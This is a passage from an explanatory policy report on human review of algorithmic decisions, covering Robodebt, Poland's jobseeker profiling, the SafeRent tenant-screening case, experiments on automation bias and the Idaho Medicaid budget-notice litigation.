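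The department had evidence of the problem before the full launch. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection by an advocacy group, includes the commission's conclusion from the pilot that, at full scale, 60 percent of the planned interventions could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Under the original plan, that would be about 520,000 interventions, which is a projection rather than a count of the debts the department raised. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

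More manual checking wouldn't have made it lawful to treat an average as proof of a debt. But an officer who obtained the pay records, as officers used to do, wouldn't have needed an average. The commission also thought the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money people owed from those years. So although those reviews were done by priority and covered only a small share of the discrepancies, they may have missed fairly little.

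The officers who remained were under pressure to complete many reviews. According to the commission, the people making decisions about the scheme measured its success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. A long-serving employee of Centrelink, the department's welfare service, told a journalist in January 2017 that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. According to a summary of the whistleblower's complaints, officers were given directions that kept them from correcting errors, and were "not allowed to check" the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. The official response was that the claims were incorrect. The commission found this misleading because the department had itself introduced a manual check, which tacitly confirmed some of the complaints.

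The EDPS uses Robodebt as an example of reviewers with the wrong intentions, who had the power and understanding to override the system but worked to targets instead. If the whistleblower was right, this is unfair to many of them, because officers who were not allowed to compare a debt with the evidence had neither the power nor the understanding. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that frontline staff have open channels for giving feedback and that managers review and respond to it. Some of those staff had identified the problem before the full launch, but nobody above them was obliged to respond.

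### What it costs to override a score

Almost every rule about human review, including Colorado's, requires the reviewer to have authority to change the outcome. *Automated Decision Making*, which Binns and Gallo wrote for the UK's data protection regulator, adds that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. An employer can grant this authority in one line of a job description, but using it may be slow or risky.

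Sometimes the reviewer doesn't know how to change the system's output. In an example from the Dutch draft, a manager gets an automatic email about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has ever shown him how to change it.

Forms are a more common obstacle. In the invented office where each reviewer closes 20 cases a day, suppose that half of the flags are wrong, and that accepting a flag takes one click while overriding it takes a ten-minute form. A reviewer who overrides all ten false flags spends 100 minutes on forms, more than a quarter of her day. A colleague who accepts every flag fills out no forms and finishes on time. Colorado's August proposal would even this out by requiring reasons for accepting a flag as well as overriding it, but a shorter form would take less time.

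Reviewers who need a supervisor's approval to disagree with the system have to wait for it and persuade another person. This doesn't always stop them. Call screeners in Allegheny County often disagreed even when they needed approval, but disagreement was evidently normal in their office. A supervisor who has to meet an error-rate target may be much less willing to approve, and reviewers will soon stop asking.

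Fear of blame can discourage a worker from overriding a score, and it is harder to remove than paperwork. She can blame the system if she accepts a wrong score, but she is responsible for the mistake if she overrides a correct one. The EDPS thinks reviewers may hold back for this reason, and that they are free to disagree only if they fear no consequences, spoken or unspoken, from their employer.

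Reviewers may put their employer's interests ahead of fairness without being threatened or told to. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's research service in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending tended to do this whether or not the company had spelled out its interests. A SNAP worker in a state with a high error rate may likewise put the state's interests first without a memo saying to do so.

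Under the Dutch draft, an organization shouldn't punish a reviewer for a mistake, but it must be able to assess her work, and incorrect decisions may still have consequences. The draft doesn't explain how to distinguish mistakes that shouldn't be punished from those that may have consequences. One workable approach would be to judge the reviewer on whether she examined the evidence and gave a reason that fitted it, not on whether her decision later turned out to be right.

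According to PPC Land (2025), several organizations that responded to the Dutch consultation warned against holding individual reviewers accountable for errors that result from wider organizational choices. They also wanted clear steps for a reviewer who doubts a score, and a record of when reviewers disagree. Such a record can help or intimidate reviewers, depending on who reads it and why.

### Poland's jobseeker profiles

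From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm to place unemployed people in one of three profiles, which determined how much help they could get. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes how it worked. The job center recorded eight facts at registration, such as age, gender and disability, and 15 more in an interview. The questions sounded open, but the adviser had to choose from fixed answers, such as the 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. The algorithm put 2 percent of jobseekers in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

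The adviser was the jobseeker's main protection against a wrong profile. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the law gave unemployed people no right to know how the system had assessed them, to challenge its decision or to demand human intervention. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling shut many unemployed people out of employment programs altogether.

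Advisers had formal authority to change a profile, but early ministry figures showed them doing so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. To find out why, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, combined interviews with documents and statistics. They found that advisers were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. Automation bias therefore doesn't fully explain the low rate, because these advisers didn't particularly trust the algorithm.

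Staff rarely overrode the tool partly because they were monitored. The ministry told staff in its handbook that the system recorded every change. An adviser from the pilot recalled that the trainer, who had helped design the tool, warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and they would have to explain themselves. The Dutch Data Protection Authority cites the study as evidence that fear of punishment kept overrides rare.

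Working conditions mattered too. The EDPS lists heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. National rules gave advisers in those offices the authority to override, but their managers did not.

Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, argue that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. Its data on jobseekers was unreliable, and its designers fitted the formula to their own assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. These flaws don't establish how many profiles were wrong, but they make it very hard to believe that more than 99 percent were right, so accuracy probably doesn't explain why advisers changed so few.

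The official figures also missed some of the disagreement. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that advisers worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. With 22 answers to choose from, for example, an adviser who knew how the scoring worked might pick the one that led to the profile she wanted. This could help her jobseeker, but not those whose advisers did not do the same. It would also leave false answers in the data and give the ministry no sign that the profile had been wrong.

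In *How Context Matters*, a later article on the same system, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) groups the influences on reviewers into four types: policy, organization, professionalism and technology. She argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected this context. Efforts to improve review need to account for both, because a course on automation bias won't help an adviser whose manager has forbidden her to change a profile.

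Austria's employment service also planned to record its advisers' changes to the score, but the stated purpose was to let managers step in when an adviser routinely accepted it. In Poland, advisers expected to have to explain a disagreement. Identical logs could therefore have encouraged advisers to disagree with the score in Austria and discouraged them in Poland.

### The landlord that would not override

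In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts. A voucher is a public subsidy that pays much of a tenant's rent. SafeRent gave her a score of 324 and recommended that the landlord decline her. She asked the management company to reconsider and sent references showing that she had paid her rent on time for more than 15 years. The company replied that it didn't accept appeals and couldn't override the screening result.

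Unlike the on-site manager in Windham, who could not see Mikhail Arroyo's record, this company had useful evidence and good reason to doubt the score. Someone who has paid reliably for that long is probably not a poor risk, and the voucher would cover part of the rent. No law required the company to follow SafeRent's recommendation, so "couldn't" most likely referred to its own policy.

Louis became the lead plaintiff in a class action, *Louis v. SafeRent*. The plaintiffs argued that SafeRent's score disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied too heavily on credit history and ignored the value of vouchers. SafeRent answered that landlords made the final decisions. Neither the landlord nor SafeRent accepted responsibility for turning Louis down.

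In November 2024, a federal judge approved a settlement in which SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and admitted no wrongdoing. For five years, SafeRent generally may not give landlords a score or recommendation for applicants who use vouchers unless an independent expert has validated the score. A landlord who gets a report without a score has to look at the applicant's records, so the settlement may lead to more substantive review even though it gives reviewers no new power.

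Because the case never reached trial, the court didn't decide whether the score was discriminatory. It also didn't decide whether a landlord must let anyone override a score or consider references like the ones Louis sent. The restrictions on scoring cover only voucher holders, and they expire. Gary Tolliver has no voucher, so a landlord could still receive his score of 540 with a recommendation to decline and tell him that nobody can change it. In Colorado, a landlord covered by the new law would have to designate someone who could change it.

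### Would overrides bring back favoritism?

A serious argument for limiting overrides is that staff may use them to treat similar people differently. Poland's government introduced profiling partly because job centers were doing this, and were giving the most employable people preferential access to programs. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020) explains that officials presented the algorithm as a way to standardize assessments across the country. WinnResidential likewise feared that leasing commissions would influence its on-site staff. An agent who can accept anyone despite a low score may favor people who remind her of herself.

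But a consistent system can repeat the same error in every case. Robodebt applied the same averaging rule to hundreds of thousands of people, and a rule that ignores vouchers will do so for every applicant who has one. Preventing overrides keeps the reviewer from adding unfairness of her own, but it does not correct any unfairness already in the system.

The risk of favoritism also depends on the kind of override. An agent who removes another man's eviction case from Gary's file is correcting a factual error, and anyone can check her work by comparing the birth dates. If she accepts an applicant with a genuine eviction because he seems to have turned his life around, another agent might reasonably disagree with her judgment. Reviewers should be able to make factual corrections immediately, noting the document they relied on. A landlord worried about favoritism could ask a second person to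 approve the judgments, but requiring a second signature for every override would needlessly delay applicants with simple mistakes in their files.

Written reasons make it possible to look for patterns. Suppose a landlord's log shows that agents accepted 30 of 100 white applicants who scored below the cutoff, but only 12 of 100 Black applicants who did. The landlord can read the reasons to check whether the agents had better evidence for the white applicants or were more generous to them. Without a log, the difference could continue for years. The organizations that answered the Dutch consultation asked for this kind of documentation, and an EDPS checklist described by DLA Piper, a law firm, includes logs, escalation procedures and authority to override.

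Poland's experience suggests that an audit limited to overrides would discourage them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. An agency can reduce this effect by auditing accepted scores just as often, and by checking in both cases whether the reviewer examined the evidence and whether her reason fits it. In the invented office, a second reviewer who rechecked 5 percent of the 1,600 properly reviewed cases would need 60 hours a month, or half of one person's reviewing time. The office would have to take those hours from its reviews or hire someone to cover them, so it should include them when working out how many flags it can handle.

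## How reviewers respond to a score

An audit can show that a reviewer accepted a wrong flag, but the office can't fix the problem until it knows why she accepted it. She may have assumed that the software was more accurate than she was. Or she may usually ignore the software but have accepted this flag because the claimant was an immigrant. Experiments can help separate these explanations, because the researcher controls what each reviewer sees and often knows which answer is right.

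### Deference, distrust and selective adherence

The best-known response is deference, or automation bias. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes two mistakes it causes. One is following wrong advice despite contrary evidence, as when the worker refuses Joan Pruitt's renewal even though her pay stubs are in the file. The other is failing to act because the system gave no alert. A worker who never opens unflagged files will miss a family that is receiving too little, and an audit of flagged cases won't reveal the mistake.

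Some reviewers trust the software too little, a problem researchers call algorithm aversion. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, people with this aversion may prefer human judgment even when they have clear evidence that the software is more accurate. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a tool for predicting reoffending, notes that people can also ignore a score. Distrust protects claimants from wrong flags, but it also leads reviewers to dismiss correct ones, including any that would have revealed an underpayment.

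A reviewer can also accept a score when it fits a stereotype and doubt it when it doesn't. This pattern, called selective adherence, is hard to spot in an office's totals because a reviewer who accepts about 60 percent of flags may look balanced.

Suppose researchers show reviewers fraud flags on made-up files. They know which flags are wrong, and the immigrants' files contain the same evidence as the files of native-born claimants. Each response would produce a different pattern of acceptance (the figures are invented):

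| Response | Correct flag, native-born | Wrong flag, native-born | Correct flag, immigrant | Wrong flag, immigrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 95% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Distrust | 25% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Selective adherence | 50% | 20% | 90% | 70% |
| Substantive review | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The researchers also need a group that judges the same files without flags, because a reviewer who refuses more immigrants may be prejudiced even without the software. If reviewers refuse 10 percent of native-born claimants and 25 percent of immigrants without a flag, and a wrong flag raises these figures to 20 and 70 percent, the flag has added 10 points for the native-born claimants and 45 for the immigrants. Another group should get the same advice from a human expert. If reviewers follow the expert just as often, they may be deferring to advice in general rather than to machines.

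### Dutch civil servants

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made a decision about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and learned that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert.

In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from the algorithm than one from the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from software or a person.

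The researchers reported no automation bias, which in their design means trusting software more than an equivalent human adviser. Reviewers who trusted both too much would show no bias by this measure and would still refuse Joan. The result is evidence that people don't place special trust in software, but it doesn't show that they check its output adequately.

The third experiment is the most relevant to benefits offices because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. They didn't follow the algorithm's advice more than the expert's either, and they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this experiment shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also have been careful about how they answered a survey that mentioned algorithms and ethnicity. The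 experiment can't distinguish a lasting change in judgment from a few months of caution.

### When a score changes what people care about

A reviewer can believe a score, interpret it correctly and still make a worse decision. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) tested this with 2,140 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. Some decided whether to approve government home-improvement loans, and others decided whether to release criminal defendants before trial. Both decisions involve more than risk. The loans exist to help low-income people who can't borrow affordably from a bank, and detention deprives defendants of liberty before any court has convicted them.

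If people refuse more loans after seeing a score, they may think the applicants are riskier, or they may have become less willing to accept the same risk. To separate these explanations, Green and Chen asked some participants only to estimate risks and others only to make decisions, since estimating a risk would have made people think about risk when they decided. They showed half of the participants the software's prediction, a percentage with no recommendation.

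The loan score made people's estimates of an applicant's chance of default more accurate and much lower. The average estimate was 38.5 percent without the score and 24.3 percent with it. The refusal rate stayed about the same, at 22.1 percent without the score and 23.1 percent with it, although the lower estimates should have led people to approve more loans.

Participants who saw the score became more cautious. When people thought an applicant had a 30 percent chance of defaulting, those without the score refused the loan about 9 percent of the time and those with it about 19 percent. In Green and Chen's simulations, the refusal rate would have fallen to 14.9 percent if the score had changed only people's estimates of risk, but with the extra caution it was 23.2 percent.

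In the bail cases, the score made people react more strongly to differences in risk. When they judged a defendant's risk to be 30 percent, they became 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain the defendant, and when they judged it to be 60 percent, they became 8.7 points more likely to. Detention fell overall, but less for Black defendants. In the simulations, the gap between Black and white detention rates was 7.5 points. It would have been 5.6 points if the score had changed only people's estimates of risk.

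Participants didn't seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't. An agency therefore can't find out how much a score matters by asking its reviewers.

The same thing could happen to Gary Tolliver even after the screening company corrects his file. Suppose his new score is 610, and the leasing agent correctly concludes that he will probably pay. She may still give his references less weight than she would if the report contained no score.

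Green and Chen had to infer the perceived risk behind each decision from other participants' average estimates, so they can't show that any one person became more cautious. They also know of no government that uses a score for such loans. The loan result is a reason to worry that a benefits score might affect caseworkers in a similar way, but testing that would require repeating the experiment with caseworkers.

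### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, tested whether professionals would prevent a biased system from discriminating. This is the experiment the EDPS cited about reviewers who put their employer's interests first. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking for the study, published as *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

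The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained software to predict how well an applicant would do. A "generic" version considered gender and nationality and favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

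Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with one of the two systems. The researchers paid the professionals according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed, and told those using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the software rated one applicant far above the other, they picked the higher-rated one only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always accepting the software's choice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion.

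The influence was weak, but it still changed whom the professionals chose. Without software, they somewhat favored women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair version, and they discriminated against women when they used the generic one. The generic version also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair version did not remove the bias based on nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues say that participants overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences. But participants' stated preferences affected their choices as much with either system as with none. The software evidently neither reduced nor increased the effect of people's prejudices on their choices.

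The European Commission (2025) concluded in its summary that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for reviewers with no particular reason to prevent discrimination. These professionals earned money for picking applicants who performed well, and the generic version predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91 percent against 85 percent on the researchers' own data). Reviewers whose pay or appraisal depended on spotting discrimination might have behaved differently.

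### What happens outside the laboratory

Most participants in these studies were not making decisions as part of their jobs, and nobody lost a home or a benefit because of their answers. Lay participants may also hurry. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked members of the public to predict whether offenders would be rearrested, and most judgments took less than ten seconds.

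Green and Chen reply that professionals share many of these weaknesses, since judges show racial bias in experiments much as lay people do, and framing affects the choices of finance professionals even more than those of the public. But the lay participants also worked without office pressures such as an error-rate target, a backlog or a form to fill in after each override. In Poland, such pressures held down the override rate even though advisers distrusted the algorithm.

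The experiments also didn't test people's ability to check facts, which matters for benefits decisions. Participants had to judge from the facts on the screen and couldn't open a pay stub or phone an employer.

Studies of real decisions are rarer, and the best ones come from courts and hiring. They have mixed results:

- *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a randomized trial in which a judge received pretrial risk scores in some cases and not in others. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.
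- In Kentucky, Albright studied bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations given to judges changed but the predictions stayed the same. As the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* explains, adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even though they had learned nothing new about the defendant's risk.
- Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gave 181 professional recruiters software of varying quality to help them review nearly 8,000 résumés. Those with the more accurate software made less effort and chose less accurately than those with the weaker version.

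The Kentucky result suggests that showing "decline" next to Gary's score of 540 could influence the reviewer separately from the score itself. A recommendation may also give the reviewer something to cite in her defense if her decision turns out badly.

Dell'Acqua's result poses a problem for an agency that improves its software. If the share of wrong flags falls from 50 percent to 5 percent, reviewers may reasonably stop looking closely, and the few claimants still wrongly flagged will get a worse review than before.

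### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who also ran the loan experiment, argues that laws requiring human oversight are harmful as well as ineffective. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and court or agency papers. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasized that staff keep their discretion, and seven required oversight to be "meaningful." All of them depend on people being able to recognize and correct an algorithm's mistakes.

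According to Green, the evidence mostly contradicts this assumption. Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover the many public systems in which a person already decides, and they encourage the nominal review that Wagner warned about. A right to request review afterwards helps only if the person already harmed by the decision knows about the right and has the means to use it.

Giving reviewers discretion does little better, because they tend to choose badly which outputs to override. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, mostly to detain people who would be released based on their score, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

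Rules on "meaningful" oversight typically require the reviewer to have authority, understand the system and consider everything relevant. Green objects that most reviewers of high-stakes decisions already have this authority, that explanations often increase people's trust in wrong outputs, and that automation bias persists even after training.

He concludes that the rules leave an algorithm's faults largely in place while making it look safe to adopt. An agency can praise the software as more objective than its staff, then tell critics that its staff make the final decision. Austria's employment service did both, calling its jobseeker score precise but also only a "second opinion."

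The reviewer also gets blamed for the software's mistakes. After face-recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. The people who bought the software had far more control over its error rate than the investigators did.

Green doesn't want agencies to remove the reviewers and let the software decide. He would replace the general requirement for oversight with a two-stage procedure that an agency must complete before using an algorithm. In the first stage, it explains in writing why the algorithm is appropriate. Some uses would be off limits altogether, and he mentions predictive policing as one that many critics want banned. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

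| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or entirely automated | People decide, with the algorithm only if tests show it helps |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm only if tests show it helps | People decide alone |

If people and software will work together, the agency must test the combination, first with lay participants and then with its own staff, and keep monitoring it afterwards. In the second stage, the agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body must approve it. Similarly, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the city council's consent to use surveillance technology.

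Walter (2023), a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, similarly proposes that people should monitor AI only where someone has shown that such monitoring works for the case in question. Both proposals shift the burden of proof away from critics. Under most current rules, an agency only has to appoint a reviewer, and critics have to show that the reviewer is ineffective.

Public approval is the less certain part of Green's plan. A council could approve a fraud score because it is expected to save money, and benefit claimants have little influence over most councils. The testing requirement would be valuable even without public approval.

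### Can reviewers catch errors after all?

The best evidence against Green's view comes from a study in Allegheny County, where call screeners corrected many scores that were too low. Green acknowledges this study but cites other evidence that wrong outputs make experts' judgments worse. *Ghosting the Machine* describes further research on the county's tool, which found that screeners also reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children that the tool alone would have created. They did this by looking at the whole situation and allowing for the tool's limits.

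These screeners had information the score didn't reflect, which matters a lot for Green's argument. He emphasizes that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask those people to judge the predictions. This is a serious problem when the question is whether a defendant will be rearrested. But a worker can check whether Joan's employer paid her three times in one month by reading the dates on her pay stubs, which doesn't require forecasting anything better than the software does.

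His evidence is therefore much stronger against reviewing predictions than against checking facts. A worker can confirm a date of birth, a pay period or the outcome of a court case, but is much less likely to be able to tell whether a tenant score of 540 should have been 570. Landlords in So's study were harsher on applicants with records when they saw a risk score, which suggests that people are bad at reviewing predictions.

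Agencies often don't give reviewers the evidence or the time that reviewers had in Allegheny. Green could answer that this makes Allegheny an exception, but it is an argument for requiring those conditions.

To settle the matter for a particular office, somebody would have to count both the errors that reviewers correct and the ones they introduce. Suppose the software flags 1,000 cases, and 200 of the flags are wrong:

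| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags that reviewers correct | 120 | 40 |
| Correct flags that reviewers mistakenly reject | 40 | 120 |
| Errors left after review | 120 | 280 |

Office A's reviewers reduce the errors from 200 to 120, while Office B's increase them to 280. Both offices override 160 flags, so they have the same override rate. Green's description fits Office B, and the reply fits Office A. The errors also need to be weighted by severity, because wrongly rejecting a flag may cost the state $50, while wrongly accepting one may leave a family without food.

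The most useful experiment would take place in a benefits office, where caseworkers would review files whose correct answers the researchers know, including some with planted errors. It would randomly vary whether caseworkers see the primary evidence and how much time they have. If caseworkers with pay stubs and enough time still performed like Office B, Green would be right even about factual errors.

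For now, benefits agencies mostly have to guess which kinds of human oversight work. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) acknowledge in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report for two US advocacy organizations, that existing research doesn't establish this. They still state that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, but the source they cite, Green's article, argues nearly the opposite.

### Training, deciding first and written reasons

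Training is the most common remedy, but the evidence for it is modest. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output, though he accepts that training can reduce some aspects of the bias. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say it isn't yet clear what training for benefits reviewers should contain.

A general warning about discrimination seems unlikely to be enough. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals knew that the generic system might lead them to discriminate, but still followed it as often as the fair one. The experiment had no group that used the generic system without a warning, so the warning may have had some effect.

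Feedback might teach reviewers more. Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and workshops, where participants complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right and said they wanted guidance on when to override. A benefits office could give each worker a monthly list of their refusals that a hearing officer reversed, with the document that showed each refusal was wrong. The list would cover only claimants who appealed, and none of these studies tested the idea.

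**Deciding before seeing the score** has better support. Green cites two experiments, one of them in Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved their use of an algorithm's advice. Green considers the method promising but wants more evaluation. Neither experiment took place in a benefits office.

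Making a first decision before seeing the score would probably help most when the reviewer has the primary evidence. A worker who reads Joan's pay stubs first will notice the three paydays, and "income over limit" will look odd. Without the stubs, her first decision would be a guess, and she would have good reason to abandon it when the score appeared.

The method also takes time. In the hypothetical benefits office, two extra minutes on each of the 4,000 monthly flags would add up to about 133 hours, which is more than one reviewer works in a month. The office could use the method only for decisions that would end or cut a benefit. Recording each worker's view before and after she sees the score would show how much the score changes it, even if she doesn't notice its influence.

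The evidence on requiring **written reasons** is indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that people are less prone to automation bias when they expect to answer to others for their decisions. Requiring reasons could create that expectation, but only if somebody reads them and reviewers can't paste "evidence reviewed, score confirmed" into every file.

Some agencies require reviewers to give reasons and get a supervisor's approval only when they override the score. Green lists this requirement among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. A rule that reviewers name the document supporting their decision, whether they accept or override the score, would be harder to satisfy without opening the file.

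Explanations of the score should be treated more cautiously than they usually are. In studies that Green cites, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one team found this effect even when the explanations were unrelated to how the algorithm worked. People were also less able to detect a model's mistakes when they could see how it worked. These studies tested explanations of the algorithm and did not test access to the primary evidence.

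## What the affected person is told

Joan Pruitt knows that her employer paid her three times that month, which the software and the eligibility worker may both have missed. She will mention it only if the refusal letter gives her a reason to. Reconsiderations and appeals depend on the affected person, who has to ask for them and usually has to explain what went wrong.

To ask for a useful review, she needs to know:

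- that the agency used an automated score, so she doesn't assume that a person has already read her file
- which facts the score rested on, so she can spot one that is wrong or out of date
- which rule the agency applied to those facts, because a correct fact can still lead to a wrong result
- what would change the result, so she knows which document to send

### Two refusals of the same claim

Suppose the state refuses Joan's SNAP renewal and sends her this notice:

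> We have denied your SNAP renewal because your household income exceeds program limits. We made this decision under federal and state regulations. You may request a fair hearing within 90 days.

Joan earns about $1,780 a month. The notice gives neither the limit nor the income the state counted, so she may conclude that people with her wages no longer qualify. If she objects, she will probably send the same three pay stubs, and the software will again add them up to $2,460.

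A usable notice about the same claim could read:

> We have refused to renew your SNAP benefits because our software calculated your monthly income as $2,460, and the limit for a household of two is $2,300. The software added three $820 payments from your employer, on May 1, May 15 and May 29, and assumed that you receive this total every month. Section 12 of the state SNAP manual counts the income you usually receive in a month. If yours is $2,300 or less and nothing else has changed, you still qualify. If a payment is wrong, or May was not a typical month, you can call Dana Ortiz at this office, who can change the decision. You may also request a fair hearing within 90 days.

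Only the second notice shows that the software treated a month with three paydays as a normal month. Joan finds the mistake by comparing that assumption with the rule. A list of the payments alone might not have been enough for her to find it, since all three are genuine and the sum is right.

The second notice would cost the state little more to produce, because the software already holds every figure in it. Such a notice would be harder to write when a machine-learning model combines hundreds of factors to make the decision, and it wouldn't help someone who can't read it or is too ill to respond. Many people in Idaho's disability program couldn't respond to a notice without help.

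### K.W. v. Armstrong

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Each participant gets an annual budget. An assessor interviews the participant and usually a relative or guardian, and fills out a form of about six pages on needs such as feeding and toileting. The assessor then enters the answers into software, which starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one participant, K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before making other adjustments.

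In July 2011 the state changed the formula. According to the Ninth Circuit's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), it lowered the starting sum from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, changed the weights and stopped counting the need for help with mobility as a separate factor. It also began counting living situation, which could offset some of the reduction. Many budgets fell that autumn. The notices gave the new amount and mentioned the needs assessment and a review of the case file, but did not explain the cut. Someone whose needs had not changed had no way to learn that the formula had.

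Participants sued in January 2012. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a "trade secret," according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants. The court stopped the cuts and barred new ones until it had approved a better notice.

The first redraft explained in general terms how the state calculated budgets, and attached the participant's own calculation and needs assessment. Judge B. Lynn Winmill rejected it and a second version because they still didn't explain why the budget had changed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the order against the cuts. Under its standard, a notice must contain enough detail for the participant to "prepare a responsive defense."

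The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the third version, which came closer. The assessor could tick a box to show that she had "observed or verified" a change in the participant's abilities. If she lowered a man's needs score because someone had told her that he could now dress himself, she could tick the box without naming her source, and he would have nothing to rebut. Winmill rejected this version too, and suggested a separate box for verified changes with a space to explain how she had verified them.

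The notices mattered so much because the budgets were often wrong. The state had built the tool from 733 of 3,512 participant records, after discarding or losing the rest because of errors and missing data. Its own staff estimated that the tool set an inadequate budget for 10 to 15 percent of participants, but nobody had checked the actual number. The state had once let participants ask a person to reconsider their budget, but it had abolished these reviews, even though 62 percent of them had ended in a higher budget. That rate is strong evidence that the reviews were substantive, though it isn't the tool's error rate, because people with low budgets were presumably the most likely to ask.

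The appeals that remained were much weaker. A program manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety," a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined, and participants didn't learn why a manager had refused. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients couldn't read the notice and none could prepare an appeal without a lot of help. The court therefore ordered the state to secure a commitment from a competent helper for each participant before confirming a cut to that participant's budget.

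Participants also couldn't copy questions from the booklet in which the assessor had scored them, though they could look at particular ones. The publisher objected that copying would reduce its sales and let people rehearse their answers. Hearing officers refused to make the state produce the booklet at appeals. Assessors had to transfer scores by hand from 17 pages to separate worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

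Winmill weighed these interests under the constitutional test for due process, which considers how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much another safeguard would help, and how much that safeguard would burden the government. He found that the risk of mistakes outweighed the publisher's concerns. A protective order could limit what participants did with the booklet, and most would need only the scoring pages and worksheets. He also held that the tool was so unreliable that it violated due process, and ordered the state to plan improvements and regular testing.

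The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that the state agreed in a settlement to develop a new way of setting budgets and to disclose the standards it used. Until it did so, it had to keep benefits at their earlier, higher level.

The state then chose the SIS-A tool, whose publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), wouldn't let participants see the assessors' manual. The state asked the court to allow this restriction. The *Memorandum Decision and Order (Dkt. 577)* (2023) shows that the state's proposed notice was far better than the one from 2011. It would have included the participant's rating on every item, the scoring key, the services assumed for someone with those needs and the rates for those services. The plaintiffs also wanted the manual, but only on request and only for people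 whose budgets had fallen. AAIDD refused "under any circumstances," although it sold the manual on its website.
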